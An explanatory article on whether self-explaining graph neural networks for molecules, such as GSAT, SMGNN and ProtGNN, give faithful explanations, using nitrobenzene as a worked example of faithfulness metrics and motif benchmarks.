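# Do self-explaining graph networks for molecules explain their own predictions?

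## What is a self-explaining graph network for molecules, and what does it promise?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Chemists use such networks to predict a molecule's properties from its structure. An ordinary graph network outputs only a prediction, while a self-explaining one also outputs an explanation, usually the atoms and bonds that supposedly decided the result. Papers also call self-explaining networks self-explainable, self-interpretable or inherently interpretable. The alternative is a post-hoc explainer, a separate method applied to a trained network to estimate which parts of the input mattered.

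### From a molecule to a prediction

In a molecular graph, each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. Chemists often leave out the hydrogens and keep only the other, "heavy" atoms. Nitrobenzene, the running example, has nine heavy atoms: six carbons in a ring, a nitrogen attached to one of those carbons, and two oxygens attached to the nitrogen. Nine bonds connect them, with six around the ring, one between carbon and nitrogen, and two between nitrogen and oxygen. The nitrogen and its oxygens form a nitro group. This is a functional group, a small arrangement of atoms that recurs across molecules and gives them characteristic chemical properties.

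The network starts from a list of numbers, a vector, for each atom. It records such things as the element. Bonds can have vectors too. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave a common description of what many networks then do, which they called message passing. Every layer of the network updates every atom's vector from those of its neighbours:

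h(v, t+1) = U( h(v, t), Σ M( h(v, t), h(w, t), b(v, w) ) )

Here h(v, t) is the vector of atom v after t layers, b(v, w) describes the bond between v and w, and the sum runs over all atoms w bonded to v. The function M computes a message from each neighbour, and U merges the summed messages with the atom's own vector. Training adjusts both functions. After the last layer, a readout step combines the vectors of all atoms, often by adding or averaging them, and turns the result into a prediction.

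To see how far information travels in a toy version, suppose each oxygen in nitrobenzene starts with the number 1 and every other atom with 0, and each layer adds the neighbours' numbers to the atom's own. After one layer, the nitrogen holds 2, from its two oxygens. After two layers, the carbon next to the nitrogen holds 2. After three layers, the two ring carbons next to that carbon also hold 2, although they are three bonds away from any oxygen. In general, after L layers an atom's vector carries information from atoms up to L bonds away. The carbon next to the nitrogen needs three layers to draw on all nine atoms, and the carbon on the far side of the ring needs five. (Some networks remove this limit by adding a virtual node that connects to every atom.) The vector of a ring carbon in a trained network therefore describes both the carbon and its surroundings, so any score based on that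 vector also reflects the surroundings.

### The extractor and the classifier

Most self-explaining graph networks divide the work between two components. An extractor e takes the molecule G and outputs a mask, a set of scores from 0 to 1 for the atoms or bonds. A classifier g takes the masked molecule and makes the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write the whole design as

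f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor and the classifier are usually both graph networks. The extractor runs message passing over the full molecule, and a small neural network then converts the vectors of the two atoms in each bond into a score for that bond. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduces GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), in which the extractor and the classifier are the same network apart from their last layers.

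GISST, which Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability*, has a simpler extractor. It computes a bond's score from the raw features of the two atoms, with no message passing beforehand. If the element were the only feature, GISST would have to give every carbon–carbon bond in the dataset the same score, including all six ring bonds in nitrobenzene. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, removed this limitation with SMGNN (Simple Modular GNN), which combines GSAT's extractor with GISST's training penalty. The drawback is that a ring bond's score can now depend on the nitro group.

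The scores act as weights on the messages inside the classifier. A bond with score 0 carries no message, and a bond with score 0.5 carries its message at half strength. GISST also masks atom features, using one score per feature, shared by all atoms.

Suppose an extractor scores nitrobenzene's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds at 0.95 each, the carbon–nitrogen bond at 0.80, and the six ring bonds at 0.05 each. These scores form a soft mask, which needs a further rule to determine the explanation subgraph, the part of the molecule marked as relevant. A hard mask needs no such rule because every score is 0 or 1. One common rule for soft masks is to keep every bond that scores above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the nitrogen–oxygen and carbon–nitrogen bonds, and the six ring bonds become the complement, the part marked as irrelevant. The other common rule, top-k selection, keeps the k highest-scoring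 bonds. With k = 4, the explanation would also include one ring bond, even though it scored only 0.05.

If the cut is applied only to the drawing, the chemist sees three bonds while the classifier receives all nine, six of them faint. Those faint bonds are one possible route for leakage, the passage of information from the complement into the prediction.

### What training rewards

The training data normally contain molecules and their labels, with no indication of which atoms matter. The extractor and the classifier learn together, by minimising a sum of the form

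prediction loss + β × conciseness term

The prediction loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and β sets the weight of the conciseness term. Without that term, the extractor could score every bond 1, and the explanation would be the whole molecule. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) list several versions of the term in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*.

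SMGNN has a size penalty, the sum of the scores divided by the number of bonds. The example mask above sums to 3.0, so its penalty is 3.0/9, or 0.33, against 1 for a mask that keeps everything. SMGNN takes a further term from GISST, a penalty on the entropy of each score p,

−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. It pushes soft scores towards the extremes. (Lin and colleagues print the formula without the minus signs, but this is the effect they describe.)

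GSAT works by adding noise. At each training step it keeps a bond with probability p and otherwise drops it, in a smoothed form that lets training adjust p. The conciseness term measures how far p departs from a fixed probability r, the chance of heads for a biased coin that statisticians call a Bernoulli prior. Summed over the bonds, it is

Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−r)) ]

Miao and colleagues set r to 0.7 by default. At that value, the penalty is zero for a bond with p = 0.7, 0.36 for a bond that always stays, and 1.20 for a bond that never stays. The conciseness term can penalize certain removal more than three times as heavily as certain retention because GSAT limits information, not size. Bonds that do not help the prediction drift towards p = 0.7, where random deletion makes them unreliable carriers of information, while useful bonds rise towards 1. The explanation consists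 of the bonds ranked highest by p. Miao and colleagues deliberately left its size unconstrained, because the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a fragment with ten carbons, and no single size would suit both.

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DIR, which instead fixes the size of the selected part in advance. It keeps the highest-scoring share of the edges, for instance 40%. In nitrobenzene that is 3.6 bonds, so three or four after rounding, whether the real cause is one atom or the entire ring. In place of a size penalty, training pairs each selected part with the unselected parts of other graphs and minimises both the average loss and its variance over the pairings. The reasoning is that a part that really determines the label should predict it equally well whatever it is attached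 to. After training, DIR predicts from the selected part only.

In the paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues analyzed the size penalty and GSAT's divergence in the ideal case, where the network is perfectly accurate and its scores are all at the extremes (r and 1 for GSAT). Both terms then reduce to a constant times the number of bonds kept at 1, and the total loss is lowest for the smallest subgraph from which the classifier still gets the label right. If a single nitrogen–oxygen bond were enough for the classifier to output "mutagenic", keeping only that bond would give a lower loss than keeping the complete nitro group. The loss has no term for which atoms the extractor relied on to choose the subgraph.

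Some self-explaining networks do without this kind of selection:

- Prototype designs such as ProtGNN, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, compare the molecule's vector with a few learned vectors that stand for typical patterns of each class. The similarities determine the prediction, and the explanation shows the training fragments closest to those patterns.
- Concept designs first translate the input into higher-level features, which for a molecule might be functional groups, and predict from those features alone. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, describe the final step as a transparent one, for example a weighted sum with few terms.
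- Additive designs, such as the graph neural additive network of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, learn a separate function for each feature and add up the results. A reader can then inspect what each feature contributed.

### The promise

A chemist who learns that a compound will probably cause mutations wants to know what to change. The next compound might keep the ring and replace the nitro group, but that work is wasted if the ring is responsible. *MPGE* (2026), a paper on explaining molecular predictions, lists mutagenicity, biological activity and passage into the brain as typical targets, all of which cost far more to test through synthesis and laboratory work than to predict. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes the same need in drug discovery, where a medicinal chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule drive its activity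 as well as whether the prediction is right. For Miao and colleagues, finding the responsible functional groups can matter more than accuracy, since it may guide further experiments.

Post-hoc explainers offer such information, but they approximate a network that was not designed to be explained. Self-explaining networks are meant to remove the approximation. Lin and colleagues (2020) wrote that in inherently interpretable models, "the explanations provided were those that the model actually used in its computation". Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same claim for ProtGNN, saying that its explanations take part in the classification, whereas post-hoc explanations are produced afterwards. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, give the strictest version of the claim, in which the classifier uses only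 the extracted subgraph.

Miao and colleagues went further in 2022 and offered a proof. It assumes that every graph contains a subgraph that determines its label, up to random noise, and that the label, without the noise, identifies the subgraph. Under these assumptions, the subgraph is an optimal solution of the ideal objective from which they derived GSAT, and patterns that merely happen to accompany the label are excluded. The second assumption is demanding for molecules, because a nitro group, an amino group or something else could be the cause of the same "mutagenic" label. The theorem is also about the optimum of an objective, which a trained network may not reach.

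The design was also supposed to sacrifice little accuracy, and the evidence that it does so is fairly good. Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on MolHIV, a set of molecules labeled for activity against HIV, by measuring how often a network ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Adding GSAT to one standard network lowered this figure from 0.767 to 0.765, and adding it to another raised it from 0.789 to 0.802. Azzolin and colleagues found that GSAT and SMGNN both reached 79% accuracy on MUTAG, a small set of molecules labeled for mutagenicity, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. That gap is about as large as the spread between runs.

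The formula f(G) = g(e(G)) guarantees that the classifier g receives only what the extractor e passes on. But the extractor processes the entire molecule, so the prediction can still depend on any atom in it. The architecture alone therefore cannot fulfill the promise that a prediction depends only on its explanation.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it shows what the network's prediction depends on. It is plausible if it matches what a chemist, or whoever made the dataset, expects. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, Azzolin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a graph network can get a perfect score on AIDS, a dataset of chemical compounds labeled for activity against HIV, with a simple rule about the number of atoms. A faithful explanation of such a network's predictions would point to the number of atoms,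 whereas a chemist would expect some chemically meaningful group.

A network that has learned this rule might highlight a nitrogen-containing ring in each active compound. A chemist may well find this explanation convincing, because many drugs contain such a ring. But replacing the ring with a chain of the same number of atoms would not change the prediction, and adding atoms at the other end of the molecule could reverse it. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would have to show that every atom counts equally. This would look useless to the chemist, but it would be valuable because it would expose a flaw in the dataset.

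Published evaluations often measure plausibility. For MUTAG, Miao and colleagues follow earlier work and treat the nitro and amino groups of mutagenic molecules as the correct explanation, so a mask over a nitro group scores well whether or not the classifier used that group. A test of faithfulness involves changing the molecule and recomputing the prediction. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should stay the same when the rest of the molecule changes (sufficiency) and shift when the explanation subgraph changes (necessity).

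## What would make a built-in explanation faithful?

Testing sufficiency and necessity requires choosing which changes to the molecule count and how to measure a change in the output. In their study of faithfulness measures, Azzolin and colleagues start from the most demanding version. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement alters the network's output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation subgraph alters the output, and strictly faithful if it meets both conditions.

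In the nitrobenzene example, the explanation consists of the carbon–nitrogen bond and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds (the "nitro bonds" from here on), and the six ring bonds are its complement. If the allowed changes are bond deletions, there are 63 ways to delete one or more ring bonds, and strict sufficiency requires the output to stay the same under all of them. There are seven ways to delete one or more nitro bonds, and strict necessity requires the output to change under every one.

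A sensible explanation can fail to be strictly necessary. Suppose a network outputs "mutagenic" whenever a molecule contains at least one nitrogen–oxygen bond. Nitrobenzene has two, and an explanation that highlights both includes everything the prediction depends on. Yet deleting one bond leaves the other, so the output stays the same.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful also depends on whether the output being tested is the predicted probability or the label. A deletion that lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.90 to 0.85 changes the probability but not the label. Faithfulness depends equally on which changes to the molecule the test allows. Most measures allow only deletions, although a chemist is as likely to add a group as to remove one. If additions are allowed, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because the tester can add whatever pattern marks the opposite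 class.

A single changed output disproves strict sufficiency. Proving it by testing means trying every allowed change. This is easy for six ring bonds but takes far more computation for a complement of 30 bonds, which has over a billion sets of bonds that could be deleted.

### From a verdict to a score

In practice, researchers sample some changes and average their effects. Azzolin and colleagues showed that the usual faithfulness measures, which a later section compares, all fit one template:

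sufficiency = exp( − average change in output when the complement is altered )

necessity = 1 − exp( − average change in output when the explanation is altered )

faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / ( sufficiency + necessity )

The tester chooses the probability distribution of the alterations and how to measure the change in output. The exponentials put the sufficiency and necessity scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays close to the lower one, so excellent sufficiency cannot make up for poor necessity.

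Suppose a network gives nitrobenzene a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. Deleting any one nitro bond changes the probability by 0.50. Deleting either of the two ring bonds nearest the nitro group changes it by 0.20, and deleting any of the other four ring bonds changes it by 0.05. The tester deletes one bond at a time, and each bond is equally likely to be chosen.

For the three nitro bonds, the average change from altering the complement is (2 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.05)/6 = 0.10, so sufficiency is exp(−0.10), or 0.90. The average change from altering the explanation is 0.50, so necessity is 1 − exp(−0.50), or 0.39. The same calculation gives the scores of a smaller explanation and two larger ones:

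| Explanation (invented numbers) | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon–nitrogen bond only | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Three nitro bonds | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Nitro bonds and the two nearest ring bonds | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| All nine bonds | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Enlarging an explanation raises its sufficiency because the influential bonds move out of the complement, but lowers its necessity because more of the random deletions hit bonds that barely affect the prediction.

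Every deletion in this example changes the probability at least slightly, so the only explanation that passes the strict test is the whole molecule, which has nothing outside it to alter. Yet the whole molecule has the lowest graded score in the table. The strict and graded versions can therefore rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

A perfect score is also impossible here. A probability can change by at most 1, so necessity cannot exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, and faithfulness cannot exceed 0.77. Other ways of measuring the change have different maximums, so a score of 0.55 is hard to interpret without its formula.

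A faithfulness score also means little without the distribution of alterations used to compute it. Azzolin and colleagues proved that, for suitable networks and inputs, changing this distribution can move a score across its entire range. They also tested for this effect on Motif2, a set of synthetic graphs in which one of three attached shapes determines the label. When the tester only deleted edges outside the explanation, GSAT scored 84 out of 100 for sufficiency and a similar network called LECI scored 82. When the tester also replaced the part outside the explanation with its counterpart from other graphs, LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78. These gaps are about the size of the variation between training runs, so the reversal illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often rankings change in practice.

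The number of deletions also shouldn't depend on the size of each molecule. Suppose an explanation has two bonds, only one of which matters, and the tester deletes a number of its bonds equal to 10% of the bonds in the molecule. In a molecule with ten bonds, the tester deletes one and hits the important bond half the time. In a molecule with 20 bonds, the tester deletes both and always hits it. The same explanation looks more necessary because the molecule is larger. Azzolin and colleagues therefore base the number of deletions on the average graph size in the dataset. Measured this way, the necessity of GSAT's explanations on Motif2 fell from 54 to 34 when the explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, which is consistent with the nitrobenzene example.

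They also scored real molecules from BBBP, a set of 2,050 compounds labeled for passage from the blood into the brain. GSAT scored 27 out of 100 for faithfulness, GISST 23, and RAGE, another self-explaining network, 33. On Motif2 the same three designs scored between 53 and 64. The low molecular scores are hard to interpret because the deletion budget was 5% of the average number of bonds, or about one bond for a molecule with 25. If a network recognises a group from several redundant cues, its prediction will hardly change when one bond is deleted, so its explanation will get a low necessity score even if it marks the right group.

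### Why an ordinary network may need the whole molecule

In the invented example, only the whole molecule was strictly faithful. Azzolin and colleagues proved that the same is true of every graph-level prediction by an injective graph network, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output. Injectivity is useful because it keeps a network from confusing molecules that differ in some relevant detail. A graph network also needs it to distinguish graphs as well as the Weisfeiler–Lehman test does, a standard procedure that compares the neighbourhoods of their nodes.

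Suppose an explanation of nitrobenzene omits one ring bond. That bond belongs to the complement, so the tester may delete it. The result is a different molecule, and an injective network must give it different probabilities. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient. The same reasoning applies to any omitted atom or bond, so only the whole molecule can be strictly sufficient. It is sufficient because it has no complement to change, and it is also strictly necessary because every change to it alters the output.

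This explanation is useless to a chemist because it is the same whatever the network has learned. For nitrobenzene, the only strictly faithful explanation would be the whole molecule, whether an injective network was trained to predict solubility or mutagenicity. Explanations of predictions about a single atom are only slightly more useful. If messages pass only along bonds, the explanation is everything within L bonds of that atom, where L is the number of layers, whatever the learned weights.

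The proof assumes that the network is injective and that every change in probability counts, however small. If only the label counts, the proof fails, because deleting a ring bond may lower the probability without reversing the prediction. It also fails if the tester tolerates small changes, and Azzolin and colleagues accept that explanations which are "faithful enough" can be smaller and more informative. They also cite work by Jaeger, who questions whether training can produce a truly injective network. The theorem is best read as a warning about the strict definition, since "every atom" is a true description of what the prediction depends on if the network's output responds to every atom.

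A two-part network, made of an extractor and a classifier, can give a strictly sufficient explanation because the network as a whole need not be injective, even if its classifier is. Suppose the extractor selects the three nitro bonds and keeps selecting them however the ring changes, and the classifier receives only those bonds and the raw features of their atoms. Changes to the ring then can't affect the prediction, so the explanation is strictly sufficient. If the classifier is injective, any change to its input changes its output, which is meant to make the explanation strictly necessary as well.

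For the argument for necessity to hold, the extractor must also keep its selection steady when the complement changes, but must not replace a damaged group with an intact copy. For example, 2,4-dinitrotoluene has two nitro groups at different positions on its ring. Suppose the extractor selects only one and the tester deletes a bond in it. The extractor may then select the other group, which can look identical to the classifier, and the output stays the same.

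Steadiness is already hard to achieve in a component that processes the entire molecule, and Azzolin and colleagues describe their construction as more of a conceptual blueprint than a design for an actual model.

### The smallest explanation and the safest one

Training with a size penalty or GSAT's divergence aims not for strict faithfulness but for the smallest subgraph that still gets the right label. In the paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues call this a minimal explanation and compare it with two alternatives. All three definitions consider only the predicted label:

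- A minimal explanation is a subgraph that gets the same label as the whole molecule when the network receives it alone, and no smaller subgraph does.
- A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph that keeps the label whichever other parts of the molecule are put back, and no smaller part of it has this property. The term comes from logic.
- A faithful explanation has high sufficiency and necessity in the graded sense, where the only change that counts is a change of label.

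Minimal and prime implicant explanations coincide when the network gives a positive label because a molecule contains a certain motif. If the rule is "contains a nitro group", the nitro group is the smallest part of nitrobenzene that gets the positive label. Putting ring atoms back does not remove the group, so the label stays positive whichever atoms are restored. Removing any part of the group loses the label, so the group is also a prime implicant explanation.

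Azzolin and colleagues proved this for positive predictions by any rule that only requires certain atoms and bonds to be present. Many chemical warning signs have this form, so the result gives some support for using self-explaining networks on such tasks. It is less useful for negative predictions. For example, toluene has no nitro group, and neither does a single carbon atom taken from it, so that one atom is a minimal explanation of the label "no nitro group".

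Minimal and prime implicant explanations can differ when the rule is a comparison. Suppose the rule is "more oxygen atoms than nitrogen atoms", which nitrobenzene satisfies by two to one. A single oxygen is a minimal explanation because one oxygen and no nitrogen satisfy the rule. But putting the nitrogen back makes the count one to one, which changes the label. The prime implicant explanation consists of both oxygens, which outnumber the nitrogen no matter which other atoms are put back. A chemist who saw only one oxygen would not learn that the other mattered too.

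The problem also shows up in trained networks. Azzolin and colleagues built RedBlueNodes, a set of synthetic graphs labeled by whether they have at least as many red nodes as blue ones. GSAT predicted the label with 99% accuracy, but it gave most edges a score near 0.3, the value of its prior r in that experiment. The scores didn't pick out a meaningful subgraph or reveal that the label depends on comparing the number of red and blue nodes.

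Minimal explanations can also fail to distinguish between rules. Take the rules "the molecule has at least one bond" and "every atom has a bond". Any one bond of nitrobenzene is a minimal explanation under both. The prime implicant explanations differ, because one bond is still enough for the first rule but the second requires a set of bonds that touches all nine atoms. The smallest such set has five bonds: the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and three alternate ring bonds. In their plain-language summary, Azzolin and colleagues warn that self-explaining networks "might give the same explanation for different reasons".

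Prime implicants are not always faithful either. Under the rule "contains a nitro group", either nitro group alone in 2,4-dinitrotoluene is both a minimal and a prime implicant explanation. But if that group is deleted, the other one preserves the label, so the explanation has zero necessity and zero faithfulness. To have any necessity, an explanation must overlap with every prime implicant, which here means including atoms or bonds from both groups. A chemist who replaced only the highlighted group would still have a compound that the network labels mutagenic.

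Azzolin and colleagues advise against training networks to output prime implicant or faithful explanations, because these can be very large and, in general, finding or checking them requires running the network on every possible subgraph. For the rule "has at least one bond", for example, the most faithful explanation is the whole molecule, even though the rule is short.

### A second channel for rules

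One proposed remedy, a Dual-Channel GNN, allows reasons that aren't subgraphs by running two models side by side. The topological channel is an ordinary self-explaining network such as GSAT or SMGNN. The rule channel adds up the feature vectors of all atoms and applies a linear model to the totals. If the features record only the element, these totals are the number of atoms of each element. A small third network combines the two outputs and learns how much weight to give each.

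Training pushes most of the linear model's weights towards zero, so a person can read the rest as a rule. On RedBlueNodes, the weights for red and blue nodes had opposite signs and similar sizes, which amounts to "at least as many red as blue". TopoFeature is a synthetic dataset whose positive graphs contain a cycle and at least two red nodes. On it, the rule channel learned a threshold of 1.23 red nodes, which means at least two, since nodes come in whole numbers.

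The combining network has to be chosen carefully, because it could use the rule channel's exact confidence to carry extra information. Azzolin and colleagues prevent this by gradually pushing both channels' outputs towards 0 or 1 during training. Without that step, the average threshold on TopoFeature was 0.17 and varied widely between runs, so the weights no longer revealed the rule, although accuracy was still 95%.

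The following results compare plain SMGNN with its dual-channel version. The AIDS row shows the F1 score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. The BBBP row shows the percentage of positive-negative pairs in which the network ranks the positive compound higher. The other rows show accuracy.

| Dataset | Data | SMGNN | Dual-channel | Channel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | synthetic graphs | 99 | 100 | rule |
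| TopoFeature | synthetic graphs | 95 | 100 | both |
| GOODMotif | synthetic graphs | 93 | 93 | topological |
| AIDS | molecules | 97 | 99 | rule, in 9 of 10 runs |
| MUTAG | molecules | 79 | 80 | topological |
| BBBP | molecules | 66 | 65 | topological, in 9 of 10 runs |

On the synthetic sets, the chosen channels match how the labels were made. When Azzolin and colleagues switched off the rule channel on RedBlueNodes, accuracy fell to 50%, while switching off the topological channel lowered it by at most one point. On TopoFeature, switching off either channel reduced the dual-channel SMGNN's accuracy to 50%. The readable rule therefore affected the prediction. It also helped on larger, unfamiliar TopoFeature graphs, where the dual-channel network reached 93% accuracy and plain SMGNN reached 55%. On one altered version of GOODMotif, however, the dual-channel network reached only 43%, against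 62% for plain SMGNN.

For molecules, the clearest success is on the AIDS dataset, where counting atoms is enough to predict the label. Azzolin and colleagues gave every atom an extra feature equal to 1, so that the features summed to the number of atoms, and pushed harder for small weights. Plain SMGNN dropped to an F1 score of 68, while the dual-channel version scored 99 with a rule that checks whether the number of atoms is at or below a threshold. The threshold averaged 13.89, excluding the one run in ten in which the network did not rely on the rule channel.

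Even a linear rule can be misread if some of its weights are ignored. In eight of the nine remaining runs, the threshold was between 12 and 15 atoms. In the other it was 22, but that figure is based only on the weight for the atom count. The published weights for that run also include substantial negative weights for three elements. For molecules made of those elements, the combined weights put the threshold between about 11 and 14 atoms, in line with the other runs.

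On MUTAG and BBBP, the dual-channel network relied on the topological channel, so the chemist again gets a highlighted subgraph, which is open to the same doubts as before. This is unsurprising because a linear model of atom totals cannot tell a nitro group from a nitrogen and two oxygens scattered across the molecule. In *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Ragno et al. (2025) take a different approach with LogiX-GIN, a graph network that learns rules in its own logic layers. They report competitive accuracy and describe the rules as aligned with the network's internal computations.

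The evidence that a second channel improves faithfulness comes from two synthetic datasets and no molecules. Azzolin and colleagues divided the faithfulness of randomly shuffled scores by that of the network's own scores. A ratio near 0 is good, and a ratio of 1 means the shuffled scores are as faithful as the network's own. On TopoFeature, the second channel reduced SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04. GSAT's ratio went from 0.42 to 0.39, but results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

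On GOODMotif, SMGNN's ratio was 1.00 with or without the second channel, so by this measure its explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones. SMGNN still predicted the label with 93% accuracy. This is the more troubling result because the label depends only on which motif a graph contains, and the theory is most favourable to minimal explanations on this kind of task.

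## What does recovering a planted motif prove?

In GOODMotif and many other datasets, a planted motif (a small pattern of nodes and edges) determines each graph's label. Researchers can therefore check a network's explanation against the motif without changing any graph. The test is quick, but it compares the explanation with the dataset's rule, which may not be the rule the network learned.

### What counts as the right answer

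BA-2Motifs is a set of 1,000 synthetic graphs with 25 nodes each. Twenty nodes form a random base, and the other five form either a cycle (a ring) or a "house" (a square with a triangular roof). The shape determines the class and is also the expected explanation.

MUTAG has no planted rule, since its labels come from laboratory results. Miao and colleagues scored explanations only for mutagenic molecules with a nitro or amino group, because only these have an expected explanation. What a network highlights in other molecules doesn't affect its score. The scored molecules also seem to overlap with the training data, because the 80% training and 20% validation split uses the whole dataset.

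Other benchmarks take real molecules and compute the labels from their structure. In the benzene task, a molecule is positive if it contains a benzene ring. In the fluoride-carbonyl task, it needs both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group, which is a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, extended this approach to seven tasks on 50,000 molecules. They also give the sizes in this table:

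| Benchmark | Data | What fixes the label | Expected explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 synthetic graphs | house or cycle | the attached shape |
| MUTAG | about 200 molecules | laboratory result | nitro and amino groups |
| Benzene | 12,000 molecules | a benzene ring | the ring |
| Fluoride-carbonyl | 8,700 molecules | fluorine and a carbonyl group | both of these |
| B-XAIC | 50,000 molecules | seven structural rules | the atoms and bonds that satisfy the rule |

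The correct explanation for nitrobenzene differs across the three older molecular benchmarks. It is the nitro group in MUTAG, the six ring carbons in the benzene task, and no atoms in the fluoride-carbonyl task.

### Scoring a mask on nitrobenzene

The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant bond scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Ties count as half, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

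Suppose a mask gives nitrobenzene's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds scores of 0.95 and 0.30, and the carbon–nitrogen bond 0.80. The two nearest ring bonds get 0.30 and 0.10, and the other four get 0.05 each. If the nitrogen–oxygen bonds are the right answer, there are 2 × 7 = 14 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant bond. The relevant bond with 0.95 scores higher in all seven of its pairs. The one with 0.30 scores higher in five, ties in one and scores lower in one, against the carbon–nitrogen bond. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is (7 + 5.5)/14, or 0.89.

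This number depends on which bonds the dataset's maker counts as part of the motif. If the carbon–nitrogen bond is also relevant, there are 3 × 6 = 18 pairs, and the same mask ranks 17.5 of them correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.97.

Larger molecules also tend to raise the score. If only the nitrogen–oxygen bonds count as relevant, adding a chain of 14 bonds, each scored 0.01, to the far side of the ring creates 28 more pairs that are easy to rank. The AUROC rises from 0.89 to 40.5/42, or 0.96, although the mask makes the same mistakes around the nitro group.

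AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A mask with 0.71 on the nitrogen–oxygen bonds and 0.70 on all the others gets a perfect 1.0, even though it passes every bond to the classifier at almost the same strength. The prediction can therefore depend heavily on the other bonds even when the AUROC is perfect.

### How well self-explaining networks find the motif

In 2022, Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with DIR and with IB-subgraph, a self-explaining network by Yu and colleagues that looks for a subgraph with little information beyond what predicts the label. Two of their test sets need a word of explanation. MNIST-75sp consists of images of handwritten digits turned into graphs of image patches, and the expected explanation is the patches that contain ink. Spurious-Motif attaches three kinds of motif to three kinds of base, and only the motif determines the class. In the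 version shown here, each motif appears on its own favoured base 90% of the time during training, but motifs and bases pair up at random in the test. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation over ten runs, or five for IB-subgraph:

| Network | BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | MUTAG (molecules) | MNIST-75sp (images) | Spurious-Motif (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
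| DIR | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.04 |
| IB-subgraph | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

GSAT did best on all four, and its results varied least between runs on the first three. DIR's 0.32 on the digits is worse than chance, so it tended to rank the background above the ink. On MUTAG, DIR's standard deviation is 0.29, large enough that a single run could produce excellent or useless explanations.

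The comparison has weaknesses. GSAT's inventors ran it, and they could try only a few settings for IB-subgraph because 100 passes through the Spurious-Motif training data took about 40 hours. The only molecular result comes from MUTAG's narrow test set. GSAT also looks weaker on a stricter measure. On a version of Spurious-Motif with a weaker bias, where motifs appear on their favoured base 50% of the time, only 52% of GSAT's five top-ranked edges belonged to the motif, though this was twice DIR's 26%.

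### A larger test on real molecules

The molecules in B-XAIC come from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and have about 35 atoms on average. In each of the seven tasks, a model predicts whether a molecule has a particular feature. The first three features are boron, phosphorus and any halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). The fourth is indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with one nitrogen. The fifth is any of the PAINS, 480 patterns that chemists associate with false positives in drug screening. The last two are having more than four rings and having a ring with more than six atoms.

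Proszewska and colleagues trained several networks, including GIN, a standard graph network, and ProtGNN, the self-explaining prototype network, with GIN inside it. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the positive and negative classes with equal weight:

| Task | Positive molecules | GIN | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2% | 99.5 | 82.1 |
| Phosphorus | 13% | 99.9 | 99.1 |
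| Halogen | 56% | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Indole | 37% | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| PAINS | 33% | 91.9 | 62.6 |
| More than four rings | 30% | 99.5 | 78.7 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 6% | 70.0 | 57.6 |

GSAT lost only a little accuracy, but another self-explaining design, ProtGNN, lost a lot on several tasks. Proszewska and colleagues suggest that ProtGNN counts rings poorly because it cannot highlight disconnected fragments.

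They ran post-hoc explainers on ProtGNN, as they did on the ordinary networks, and compared the explainers' output with the motifs. They did not score ProtGNN's own explanations, so their results show how well it predicts but not whether its prototypes match the rules.

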